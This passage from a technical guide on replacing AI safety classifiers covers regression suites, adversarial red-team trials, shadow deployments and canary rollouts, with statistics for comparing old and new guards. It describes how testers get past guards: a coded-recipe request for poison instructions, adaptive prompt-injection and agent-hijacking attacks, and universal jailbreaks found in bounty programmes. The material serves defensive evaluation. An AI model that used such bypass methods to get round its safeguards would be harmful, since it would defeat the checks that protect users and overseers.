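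Sheng and Lu tested a similar fallback, sending the 10% of items with the highest predicted risk back to the old model. Only one of three cases showed a clear gain: 1.8 points, or about three problems, on a 164-problem programming test. In the other two, the fallback lost at least as many correct answers from the new model as it gained by repairing flips. An operator using a fallback should choose which inputs to send back on one set of examples and measure the benefit on another.

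### Why a ban on all new misses would not work

An operator who rejects any guard that misses something the old one caught would reject the guard that recovers 450 items and loses 300, even though it lets through 150 fewer. They would also reject most replacements of similar quality, because even two networks with the same design and training data make different mistakes.

The rule also becomes stricter as the test grows. The same guard newly misses 4.3% of harmful items, so it has a 42% chance of showing no new misses on 20 examples but only about a 1% chance on 100. This gives an operator who wants the guard to pass a reason to test less. To have even a 50% chance of no new misses among the 6,300 items the old guard caught, a new guard could miss only about 1 in 9,000 such items.

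A limit on the overall loss is better for most examples. A ban on new misses makes sense only for the few cases where a single failure would be unacceptable, and those cases belong in the regression suite.

### What belongs in a regression suite

A regression suite is a kept collection of past failures and critical cases that every new version must pass. Software developers routinely use such tests to stop old bugs from returning. For a guard, four kinds of case are worth adding:

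- Misses that caused serious harm or could easily have done so.
- Techniques for getting past the guard that testers, users or outside researchers have reported.
- Serious new misses from earlier comparisons, including those of guards that the operator rejected.
- Harmless requests whose blocking would be costly, such as a nurse's question about an overdose.

The operator should store each case with its context, such as the earlier conversation and any files, and record the correct verdict, the policy rule behind it, the date and the reason for including the case. Without the reason, a later team may delete a strange-looking prompt that once caused an incident.

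The exact prompt from an incident is a weak test, because a guard can learn to recognize that prompt and still miss a slightly different one. Suppose someone obtained instructions for making a poison by asking for them as a recipe in a made-up code. The operator could write versions that change the poison, the code or the language, add spelling mistakes, or start with a long harmless introduction. A harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe in the same code, shows whether the guard blocks all coded text.

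### Cases that must pass and cases to judge by count

For some cases, one failure should stop the release. These might include the original prompts from serious incidents and the most direct requests for the most dangerous kinds of help. The list has to be short, because a guard with a 99% chance of passing each of 100 independent cases has only a 37% chance of passing them all.

The operator can judge the other cases by count, one technique at a time. For example, the guard might have to catch at least 45 of 50 variants of a technique. If the variants are independent, a guard that catches 95% of such prompts passes 96% of the time, and one that catches 80% passes 5% of the time. Variants of one technique are rarely independent, so the real test separates good guards from bad ones less reliably. Running the old guard on the same variants shows whether a poor result is new.

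Some guards, especially those that write out their reasoning, can give different verdicts on the same input. The operator should run each must-pass case several times on such a guard. If the guard catches a case 90% of the time, it will usually pass a single run, but ten runs have a 65% chance of including at least one miss.

### Retiring cases and keeping them secret

The operator should remove cases from the suite when they no longer test the current policy or product. The policy may now allow the request, the service may have stopped accepting that type of file, or a review may have found that the label was wrong. The operator should decide which cases to remove before running a new guard, since removing a case after a guard fails it defeats the purpose of the suite.

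A case that every guard has passed for years is worth keeping on the must-pass list, because it takes little compute and a future guard could fail it. When a group is judged by how many cases a guard passes, many easy cases can hide failures on hard ones, so the operator should leave the easy ones out of the count.

The training team should not have the whole suite, since a guard trained on its prompts could pass by memorizing them. But the team cannot fix a weakness without knowing about it. The operator can give them a description of each technique and some of its variants, and keep the rest sealed. If they need to see a sealed prompt to understand a failure, the operator moves it to the open part and someone outside the training team writes a sealed replacement.

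Test results can also leak information about the sealed prompts. A team that submits 30 versions of a guard and keeps the one with the best score has partly fitted it to those prompts without reading them. The operator should therefore limit the number of runs on the sealed part and report results by technique rather than by prompt. Another reason to restrict access to the suite is that it contains attacks that have worked.

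### Why passing gives no estimate of the miss rate

The regression suite is not a random sample of harmful requests. Suppose the invented service builds a suite from 200 harmful requests that the old guard missed. The old guard scores 0% on this suite, although it catches 90% of harmful requests overall. If the developers then train it on those 200 prompts until it catches them all, its score rises to 100%, but its true catch rate may still be close to 90%.

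A perfect score on the 200 prompts puts no upper bound on the miss rate, because the operator chose them for being past failures and the developers may have fixed exactly those. The same score on a fresh random sample of 200 prompts would put the bound at about 1.5%. A failure is more informative, since it shows that a known way past the guard works again. The operator should therefore use the suite only to reject guards, and estimate the miss rate from separate examples.

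## Testing against people who try to get past the guard

Stored examples stay the same whatever the guard does, but someone who wants a harmful answer can see when the guard blocks a request, reword it and try again. In an adversarial trial, testers do the same, and the operator records how often they get past the guard and how much work it takes.

### Why a miss rate on fixed examples does not carry over

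A miss rate describes single requests, but someone who sends ten versions of a request has ten chances to get one through. Similar versions tend to get the same verdict, but people also learn from each block, and they can reuse and share a method that works. If 100 of the invented service's 500 daily harmful requests switched to a method the guard never catches, the guard's miss rate would rise from 10% to 28%.

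*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares existing attacks on AI agents with attacks adapted to the model. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tried them on another, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. When CAISI repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

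*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap for several defences, including PIGuard, a guard that looks for malicious instructions hidden in an agent's inputs. Some defences that stopped most fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones covered only a vulnerable subset of 40.

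Every result in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) comes from an attacker who knows the defence, except for one defence that the researchers lacked the resources to test this way. The paper reports that exception. Operators could follow the same rule.

### Why attacks on the old guard flatter the new one

Testing with stored attacks that beat the old guard favors the new one, because the new guard's weaknesses are in different places. A guard trained on a known attack has a further advantage when tested on that attack. Anthropic trained its June 2026 guard for Fable 5 to block the technique that Amazon had reported, so the high block rate shows that the fix worked but not how hard it would be to get past the guard another way.

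Phang, Chen and colleagues studied this bias in language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used each of 18 models in turn to remove easy examples from a test set, then tested all the models on what remained. Models did much worse on sets filtered with the same underlying model, and the ranking changed with the choice of filter. Two sets of questions that people had written to defeat particular models showed signs of the same bias, but two sets were too few for a firm conclusion.

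Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a more recent contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They later reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Many failed even on the model on which they had originally succeeded, so rerunning stored attacks can make an unchanged system look improved. This is less of a problem for a guard that always gives the same verdict on the same input, although the protected model's answers may still vary.

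The reruns also changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the live contest, but two others did worse on the stored attacks. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes that attacks carry over from robust models to weaker ones but rarely the other way. A new guard that stops every attack that beat a weak old guard has therefore passed an easy test. Stored attacks are more useful as a starting point for testers, who can adapt them to the new guard.

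### Three measures that allow comparison

The first measure is the number of serious failures per thousand attempts. Using a rate makes trials of different sizes comparable. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, which supports this approach. The operator has to define a serious failure before the trial. For example, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

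Attempts are quick for some testers and slow for others, so the operator should also measure the hours of work before the first serious failure. A single such time is a poor estimate of the average. If serious failures take 100 hours of work on average and occur at random, the first will come within 5 hours in about one trial in 20, and after more than 300 hours in another one in 20. The operator should divide the total hours worked by all testers by the total number of serious failures, because averaging only the successful testers' times leaves out the hours of those who never got past the guard.

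The time needed to find an attack also depends on who is testing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a public bounty programme ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal attack on Fable 5, which is a single method that works across a whole range of harmful requests. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate as high as one universal attack every 333 hours, but this estimate applies only to similar testers. UK AISI made progress towards a universal attack within a brief first round of testing.

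The third measure is how many questions a single method can get answered. A universal method removes most of the guard's protection, while one that works for only one question does limited harm. Anthropic has proposed judging attacks by this breadth and by three other criteria: how far the attack takes someone beyond existing tools, how much skill and effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

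### The counts for four guard systems

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported adversarial trials of four systems. The previous-generation system screened requests and answers separately, while the other three screened them together. Those three were the exchange classifier, a two-stage system that put a smaller classifier in front of a larger one, and the production system, which used a probe as its first stage.

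| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts | One-sided p against the last generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | – |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.11 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.15 |

The production system's failure rate was about a quarter of the last generation's, but it rests on a single failure in about 1,736 hours of testing. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce so few failures if the new system were no better. It comes from the exact conditional test for two Poisson rates, which Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, describe. (A Poisson distribution describes counts of events that occur independently at a constant average rate.) The test takes the total number of failures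 as given and checks how they are divided between the systems:

p = Σ (from i = 0 to k_new) C(k, i) × s^i × (1 − s)^(k − i)

where k is the total number of failures, k_new is the number in the new system, and s is the new system's share of all attempts.

The last-generation and production systems had 14 failures between them, and the production system received 22% of the attempts. If both were equally robust, the production system would have had about three of the 14 failures on average, and one or none 15% of the time. The counts alone therefore do not show that it is better. At 95% confidence, its true failure rate could be up to 1.5 times the last generation's. The same limit is 1.8 times for the exchange classifier and 1.2 times for the two-stage system.

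Krishnamoorthy and Thomson consider the conditional test too cautious and propose one that detects real differences more often. For the production system, their test gives a p-value of about 0.09, still above 5%. Operators who use two-sided tests should also check how their software calculates them. Fay (2026), in *exactci*, gives an example in which a standard function in the statistics program R returns a significant p-value of 0.042 but a 95% interval that includes the value for no difference, because it calculates the two by different methods. Fay's package makes them agree.

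Settling the matter by counting failures would take much larger trials. Based on the sample sizes that Krishnamoorthy and Thomson calculate, a test needs about 60 failures to have an 80% chance of showing that one system fails half as often as another, if both receive equal effort. At the last generation's failure rate, that would take about 2.1 million attempts on each system. If the new system failed a third as often, about 28 failures and 1.1 million attempts on each would be enough.

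These calculations also assume that failures are independent. One skilled tester may find several related methods, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### What changed between the rounds

The four trials also differed in ways unrelated to the guards. Before testing the two-stage and production systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions. They raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones. They also gave testers sample questions with marking guides, which probably made the guards easier to beat.

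Another change could have had the opposite effect on the failure rate. Testers of the earlier systems spent credits on their attempts, while testers of the later ones had free access. If free access led them to send more careless attempts, failures per thousand attempts would fall even if the guard were no better.

The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues do not think the first change mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the guard. But a newer model may refuse more harmful requests itself, which would make the guard look more robust than it is.

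Even the count of attempts depended on the guard. To exclude people using the programme for other purposes, the researchers counted only attempts by testers whose requests the guard refused more than 5% of the time. A tester who easily got past a weak guard might fall below that limit, and leaving out their attempts would make the guard's failure rate look even higher.

### The case that the newer systems are better

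The other measures mostly agree with the counts. Four attacks on the last-generation system worked on all eight questions, and testers reported that these took an average of 27 hours each to develop. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours. Testers in the bounty programme found no such attack on the two-stage or production system. The one serious failure of the production system took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest serious failure to find in any of the other systems.

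All three newer systems guard the exchange as a whole, so it is reasonable to pool their results. They had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the last generation, for a one-sided p of about 0.045. This is only moderate evidence, because nobody chose the comparison in advance and the trials differed. Heavier blocking cannot explain the difference, since the newer systems refused less live traffic.

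Serious failures of the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours to find, less than for the exchange classifier. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal attacks on the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort. Finding no universal attacks on the production system is weak evidence on its own, because by the same conditional test there would be a 37% chance of finding none even if it were no better than the last generation.

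The combined evidence makes it likely that the newer design is harder to beat, but it is unclear by how much. An operator replacing a guard may only need to show that the new one is not much worse. Judging by the counts, all three would have met a requirement that the new system fail no more than twice as often as the old one, provided the trials were fair.

### Designing a fair trial

A fair trial tests the old and new guards at the same time, with the same protected model, questions, rewards and rules for success. Each guard runs at the threshold it will use in production. Testers should not know which guard is which, since they may try harder against one they expect to be weak. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, each participant saw the models under random names, but participants could choose their targets and move between them, so effort was uneven. An operator can avoid this by assigning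 testers at random and giving each the same number of paid hours.

Random assignment also matters because a few people can decide the result. Of the contest's five groups of near-identical attacks that worked most widely, four came entirely from four people. The largest group had 63 attacks, which an operator should count as one method rather than 63 failures.

Counting the testers who succeed is one way to limit the influence of any single tester. Suppose the operator randomly assigns ten testers to each guard for 40 hours each, and eight get past the old guard but only three get past the new one. Random assignment alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the new guard only 3.5% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. This design takes 800 hours of work and can reveal only large differences.

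With fewer testers, each can attack both guards, half starting with the old one and half with the new one. This keeps differences in skill from affecting the comparison, but what testers learn from the first guard will help them against the second, so the operator should also compare only the results from the guard each tester attacked first. After the trial, the operator can run every successful attack against the other guard. If an attack works only on the new guard, replacing the old one would remove protection against that attack.

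Outside testers have less reason to want the new guard to pass and may try things that the company's own staff would not. Before Anthropic released several of its models, CAISI and UK AISI tested successive versions of the models' guards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the testers received unprotected models, design documents, lists of known weaknesses and the guards' live scores. Most attackers have none of this, so these tests show how well a guard resists an unusually well-informed attacker. To compare the old guard with the new one, testers need the same access to both. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 after the June 2026 swap and judged both extremely strong. Anthropic published no failure counts for either.

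Most operators can't get help from a government institute, but they can hire specialists and run a public bounty programme. Bounties bring in many people with varied ideas, while specialists have the time to find more complicated weaknesses. The operator should report the two groups' results separately, since an hour of testing by one group is not equivalent to an hour by the other. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its experts found universal attacks on every system they tested, but that the time needed to find one for biological misuse differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. So even if an expert team gets past both guards, it can still show which one took more work to beat.

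## Running the new guard silently on live traffic

Ordinary traffic contains clumsy requests, unusual file types and mixed languages that testers and examples may not cover. In a shadow deployment, the operator runs the new guard on copies of live requests while the old guard keeps making every decision. The operator can then see how much real traffic the new guard would flag. If people review the flags, the operator can also tell which guard catches more harmful requests, but not how many both guards miss.

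### Setting up the run

Some cloud services have shadow testing built in. AWS's *Shadow tests* describes how it works in SageMaker, Amazon's service for running machine-learning models. SageMaker sends a copy of each request to the new model in real time and returns only the production model's response to the application. The customer can log or discard the new model's responses. Discarding them is fine when testing speed and error rates, but an operator needs the log to compare guards.

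Copying live traffic to the new guard is harder if that guard screens answers. If the old guard blocks a request, the protected model never answers it, so the new guard has nothing to screen. If the old guard stops an answer halfway, the new one sees only the first half. The operator can have the protected model write or finish these answers offline without showing them to anyone. Otherwise the new guard can't be fairly tested on many of the items the old guard caught. A probe also needs the protected model's activations, so the operator has to run it inside the production system or have a second copy of the model process the same text.

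The operator has to disconnect the new guard's verdicts from everything that acts on them. A flag often does more than block a request. It may also warn the user, count towards a suspension or open a case for investigators. The new guard also needs its own cache and computing capacity, and the service should never wait for its verdict, because a slow guard could delay real users.

Reviewers will sometimes confirm a grave request that the new guard flagged but the old guard let through. It makes sense to treat this like any other confirmed case, even though banning the user slightly changes the traffic for the rest of the run.

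The log should record each guard's score, verdict, version, threshold, response time and any errors for every request. The operator can later use the scores to calculate how much each guard would have flagged at a different threshold. Reviewers can use the scores for unflagged requests to decide where to look for misses.

Privacy rules may limit what reviewers can read. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that human experts review content only when a classifier flags potential abuse. An operator with a similar rule has to decide whether a flag from a silent guard counts. If only the old guard's flags count, reviewers see only what it flagged, and it appears to have missed nothing. If the silent guard's flags also count, reviewers can compare the two guards but still can't read a random sample of unflagged requests. Contracts with some business customers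 may also forbid the operator to keep their requests, so the results would not apply to those customers.

The operator should set the length of the run in advance, in whole weeks, since weekday and weekend traffic differ. A few days are enough to measure speed and flag rates, but comparing how many harmful requests each guard catches can take longer. If the guards disagree on about 11% of harmful requests, a paired test with a 2-point margin needs about 1,650 harmful requests. The invented service receives that many in less than four days, but collecting 1,650 grave requests would take 33 days. If anyone changes the new guard or its threshold during the run, the count has to start again.

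### Comparing the guards from their flags

Suppose the example service takes the new guard that catches 450 harmful requests the old guard misses, but misses 300 the old guard catches, and runs it in shadow mode for 14 days.

| | All requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Both guards flag | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| Only the old guard flags | 80,000 | 300 |
| Only the new guard flags | 24,000 | 450 |
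| Neither guard flags | 139,836,000 | 250 |
| Total | 140,000,000 | 7,000 |

The whole first column comes from the log. Reviewers can find the 6,000, the 300 and the 450 by reading the flagged requests, but they can't find the 250 that both guards missed or the total of 7,000 this way.

Even so, they know that the old guard caught 6,300 harmful requests and the new one 6,450. If T is the unknown total, it cancels out of the ratio of the two catch rates:

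c(new) / c(old) = (6,450 / T) / (6,300 / T) = 1.024

The new guard therefore catches 2.4% more harmful requests than the old one, whatever the total is. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio doesn't need the total either:

ratio × exp(±1.96 × √((b + c) / (x_old × x_new)))

Here b is the number of catches made only by the old guard, c is the number made only by the new guard, and x_old and x_new are each guard's total catches. The interval runs from 1.015 to 1.032.

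Medical researchers developed this approach because they can't perform a biopsy on thousands of apparently healthy people. *A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests* calls it the paired screen-positive design. Everyone takes both screening tests, and only people who test positive on at least one have the definitive examination. *Sample size calculations for comparative studies of medical tests* (Alonzo, Moskowitz and Pepe, 2002) adapts the usual sample size and confidence interval calculations to such studies. Pepe compares the design to a case-control study, which can show that smokers have several times the risk of a disease that nonsmokers have, but not what either group's risk is.

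The ratio also limits the loss in percentage points, the usual unit for a non-inferiority margin. The total number of harmful requests must be at least 6,750, the number that one or both guards caught. If the new guard catches fewer requests than the old one, dividing the shortfall by 6,750 gives the largest possible loss. A guard that passes on this calculation would also pass if the operator knew the true total.

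Reviewers could read a sample instead of all 164,000 flagged requests. They would find about 30 harmful requests in 8,000 that only the old guard flagged, and about 150 in 8,000 that only the new guard flagged. Scaling these up to the full groups gives 300 and 450. The 95% interval for the new guard's lead over the 14 days would run from about 33 to 267 harmful requests. Reading another 2,000 requests that both guards flagged would be enough to calculate the ratio, which depends little on the exact number of harmful requests in that group.

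Labelling errors are a bigger danger, because nearly all the requests are harmless. Suppose reviewers wrongly label 1 in 1,000 harmless requests as harmful. This adds about 80 false catches to the old guard's 300 and 24 to the new guard's 450, so the new guard's lead shrinks from 150 to 94. If they mislabel 1 in 370, the lead disappears. The errors favor the old guard because it raises more false alarms, so a second reviewer should check the positive labels here too.

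Another bias favors the new guard. When people reword blocked requests until one gets through, the successful attempts count as misses for the old guard, and the new guard may well flag them. But the new guard blocks nothing while it runs silently, so nobody rewords requests to get past it, and the log contains no attempts adapted to it. Reviewers can reduce this bias by counting each person's first attempt separately from later ones.

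False alarms are easier to measure in absolute terms. The old guard flagged 133,700 harmless requests (0.096% of all harmless traffic), and the new one flagged 77,550 (0.055%). The number of shared misses hardly affects these percentages, because nearly all of the 140 million requests are harmless.

### Why the catch rate itself stays unknown

The catch rates depend heavily on how many harmful requests both guards missed:

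| Shared misses | Old guard's catch rate | New guard's catch rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 95.6% | 1.024 |
| 250 (the true number) | 90.0% | 92.1% | 1.024 |
| 2,000 | 72.0% | 73.7% | 1.024 |
| 42,000 | 12.9% | 13.2% | 1.024 |

Reviewing the flags can't rule out any of these rows. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives a medical example of the same problem. Of 82 hypothetical patients scanned for lung cancer, 61 tested positive on a CT scan, an MRI scan or both, and all 61 had a biopsy. The other 21 had no biopsy, so nobody could calculate either scan's catch rate.

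Some studies assume that almost no one who tests negative on every test has the disease. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* made this assumption for women who were negative on three tests, and so could report absolute catch rates as well as ratios. The study's planners expected 0.8% of the women, or 1 in 125, to have the condition. In the invented service, only about 1 in 560,000 of the requests that neither guard flagged is harmful. But there are so many of these requests that they include 250 harmful ones, nearly half of the new guard's 550 misses.

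Reading a random sample of unflagged requests doesn't help much. If reviewers read 10,000 of them and find nothing harmful, then by the rule of three, up to 0.03% of all unflagged requests could still be harmful. That is about 42,000 requests, the last row of the table, so the new guard's catch rate could be as low as 13%.

The service's acceptance criterion requires a miss rate below 12%. The new guard has 300 known misses, so it meets this limit only if the traffic contains fewer than 580 shared misses. To show this with a random sample, reviewers would have to read about 720,000 unflagged requests and find no harmful ones. If the traffic contained 250 shared misses, they would have only a 27% chance of finding none.

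### Sampling by score

Sampling the highest-scoring unflagged requests, which helps in collecting test examples, can also help estimate the number of shared misses. Suppose 150 of the 250 shared misses are among the 100,000 highest-scoring ones. If reviewers read one in five of these, they will find about 30 misses, and each stands for five. The general formula is

estimated misses = Σ 1 / sᵢ

where the sum covers the harmful requests that reviewers find, and sᵢ is the chance that request i had of being in the sample. Here it gives 150.

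The other 100 misses are among the 139,736,000 requests with lower scores. If reviewers read 1 in 10,000 of these, or about 14,000, they have only a 1% chance of finding a miss. Finding one adds 10,000 to the estimate. In the other 99% of runs, the estimate stays near 150. The estimate is therefore correct on average but almost always too low. Even if reviewers find no misses in the low-scoring sample, there could still be up to about 30,000 among the low-scoring requests.

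Statisticians treat this as a problem of missing data. Alonzo explains that the true status is "missing at random" when the choice of which cases to check depends only on recorded data. Sampling by logged score meets this condition, but picking requests on an investigator's hunch doesn't, unless the log records what prompted the hunch.

Meeting the condition is not enough if reviewers find very few misses. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes a hypothetical cancer screening of 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Applying each group's biopsy results to the whole group lowers this to 57%. But that estimate depends on the five cancers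 found after normal scans. It would have been 69% if biopsies had found three, or 49% if they had found seven.

### A slower judge model

A large language model with more time to reason can read far more requests than people can. Suppose the operator uses one to judge a random 10 million unflagged requests, which include about 18 shared misses. If it catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1 harmless request in 10,000, it will flag about 14 misses and 1,000 harmless requests. People then read only the flagged requests, which may fit a privacy rule that allows human review after a classifier has flagged something.

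Scaling the 14 confirmed misses up to all unflagged traffic gives about 200, and dividing by the judge's 80% catch rate gives an estimate of 250 requests that both guards missed. This estimate is accurate only if the judge catches 80% of those requests, which are probably harder than average. If there were really 250 and the judge caught only 30% of them, the same calculation would give about 90. The operator can test the judge on the 750 requests that one guard caught and the other missed. The judge's catch rate is probably even lower on requests that both guards missed, so the estimate will tend to be too low.

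The judge should differ from both guards as much as possible. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier ranked attack attempts less similarly than two separate classifiers did, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data. A judge that shares a base model and training data with the new guard is likely to miss many of the same requests.

### Reports from outside

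During a shadow run, only the old guard blocks anything, so outside reports cover only its misses and make almost any new guard look like an improvement. The reports can still help estimate how many misses the two guards share, because the operator knows that the new guard caught 450 of the old guard's misses. Suppose outsiders report 14 misses and the new guard flagged nine of them, or 64%. If the 14 are typical, 450 is about 64% of all the old guard's misses, so the old guard missed about 700 in total and both guards missed about 250 of those. With only 14 reports, the 95% interval is wide, from about 66 to 830 shared misses, but it is still much narrower than the range from reading 10,000 random requests.

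The estimate's weak point is its assumption that reported misses are typical. People notice blatant harm more easily, and the new guard is probably more likely to flag it too. If it flagged 12 of the 14, the estimate would fall to 75 shared misses. Medical researchers comparing two tests have the same problem, because when both tests miss a disease, doctors discover it only if signs or symptoms appear. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* warns that the resulting bias can lead researchers to choose the wrong test.

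### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them and seeing how many in a second catch have marks. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. An operator can treat the two guards as two catches:

shared misses = b × c / a

where a is the number of harmful requests that both guards caught, and b and c are the numbers that only the old and only the new guard caught. For the invented service, this gives 300 × 450 / 6,000, or 22.5. The true number is 250.

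The formula assumes that a harmful request missed by one guard is no more likely to be missed by the other. In this example, the old guard misses 7% of the harmful requests that the new guard catches, but 45% of those that the new guard misses. Some requests are hard for both, perhaps because they are in code or in a language that neither guard handles well. Since two guards usually share some weaknesses, the operator should treat the formula's result as a minimum.

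Multiplying the result by the odds ratio, a measure of this dependence, would correct it. The odds ratio here is about 11, which gives the right answer of 250. An odds ratio of 5 would give about 110, and one of 20 would give 450. The operator can't tell from flags on live traffic which odds ratio is right. They could calculate one from labelled test examples, but it would apply only if the examples resembled live traffic.

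More advanced statistics still require such an assumption. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2014) studied two medical tests whose results depend on each other in *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence*. They note that the data alone can't determine how many people with two negative results have the disease, so their method also uses prior beliefs about how many cases each test catches.

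The operator can avoid estimating the shared misses by multiplying the old guard's catch rate on labelled examples by the ratio from the shadow run. If the old guard catches 90% of the examples, the new guard's estimated catch rate is 90% × 1.024, or about 92%. Poor examples would make this estimate less accurate, but they would not distort the comparison between the two guards, which comes from the shadow run.

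### Anthropic's run in December 2025

Cunningham and colleagues ran their production system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It flagged 0.05% of requests, a large improvement on the 0.38% that the original Constitutional Classifiers had refused, although the two-stage system developed shortly before had refused only 0.036%.

The run also showed how much computing the new system would need. Its probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive second stage, while the first stage of the earlier two-stage system passed about 10%. Because the probe itself also uses very little computing, the extra computing fell to about an eighth of the earlier system's. These figures depend on what ordinary users send, so attack examples could not have supplied them. A single month that includes the Christmas holidays may not be typical, though,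 especially for a service that many people use for work or study.

The 0.05% flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests the system missed. A guard that flagged one request in 2,000 at random would have the same flag rate and miss nearly all harmful requests. The evidence that the system stops attacks came from the adversarial trials and the tests on stored attacks.

### OpenAI's image classifier

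OpenAI evaluated its November 2026 classifier for child sexual abuse images on pictures that users had uploaded. Such evidence is especially valuable because, as OpenAI has pointed out, US law forbids testing AI models with this material, even if it is simulated. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, making each flagged image about twice as likely to show abuse.

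These figures are consistent. If the number of abusive images found stays the same and the number of flags falls to 52% of its previous level, precision rises by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or 1.92. But the rise in precision doesn't confirm that the new classifier finds as many abusive images. If it found 10% fewer, precision would still be 1.7 times as high as before. Even if both tools find the same number, they may not find the same images, which matters because the new classifier does worse on some demographic groups.

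If people labelled only images that at least one of the tools had flagged, the estimate leaves out images that both tools missed, and "roughly the same number" is a relative result, like the ratio of 1.024. OpenAI's 2025 statement that experts review content only after a classifier flags it makes this more likely. Measuring an absolute catch rate would also require labels for a sample of unflagged uploads.

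OpenAI's model card covers the online evaluation and has a separate section on interpreting its precision figures. ROOST makes free online safety tools and worked with OpenAI on the release. In *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), ROOST notes the card's explanation that precision on a held-out test set can be very different from precision on real traffic.

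Results from companies that tried the classifier early also varied. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images, while at invideo AI one flagged case in four led to a ban. The two companies measured different things on different traffic, so another operator cannot predict its own results from either figure. It would have to run the classifier in shadow mode on its own uploads.

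## Staged rollout and rollback

During a shadow run, the new guard blocks nobody and delays no answers, and attackers cannot react to it. In a canary deployment, the operator lets the new guard act on a small share of live traffic before the rest. This limits the damage from a fault and quickly reveals crashes, delays and a wrong flag rate, but a rise in misses takes far longer to show up.

### How release engineers use canaries

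Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run large online services, defines the canary as the part of a service that receives a change for a limited time, and the control as the rest. If a new version fails on 20% of its requests but handles only 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail. That 1% can be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, so engineers have to chart the canary and the control separately.

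The two groups also have to run at the same time. If an operator switches all traffic to the new guard on a Monday and compares the results with Sunday's, any difference could come from the change between weekend and weekday traffic.

Google recommends starting with a small group and clear signs of trouble, such as crashes, then moving to larger groups that can reveal subtler problems. It advises against running two canaries at once, because their effects can mix, and against using more than about a dozen metrics, because someone has to set and maintain a limit for each. Amazon's SageMaker can automate the stages. According to AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production*, customers can shift traffic in one step, two steps or several equal steps. SageMaker then monitors the customer's chosen alarms during a set "baking period" and can automatically return traffic to the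 old model if one goes off.

For the invented service, the stages might look like this:

| Share of traffic | Length | Harmful requests | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 10 | 120 |
| 10% | 5 days | 250 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 7 days | 1,750 | 21,000 |

The operator should write the stop rules before the first stage, and *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that somebody needs explicit authority to stop the rollout. The rules could be to return to the old guard if:

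- the new guard's time-outs exceed twice the control group's;
- its flag rate fails a statistical test chosen in advance;
- a reviewer confirms a grave miss that the old guard would have caught.

As in a shadow run, any change to the new guard or its threshold means starting again.

### What a canary can detect

At 1% of traffic, the new guard screens about 70 requests a minute. If a tenth of its verdicts time out, the operator sees seven failures a minute and can stop the rollout almost at once.

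A wrong flag rate takes longer to notice. The new guard should flag 0.06% of requests, or about 60 a day in the canary, with a standard deviation of √60, or about 8. If a wrong threshold makes the guard flag 0.10% instead, it will raise about 100 flags a day, about five standard deviations above the expected count.

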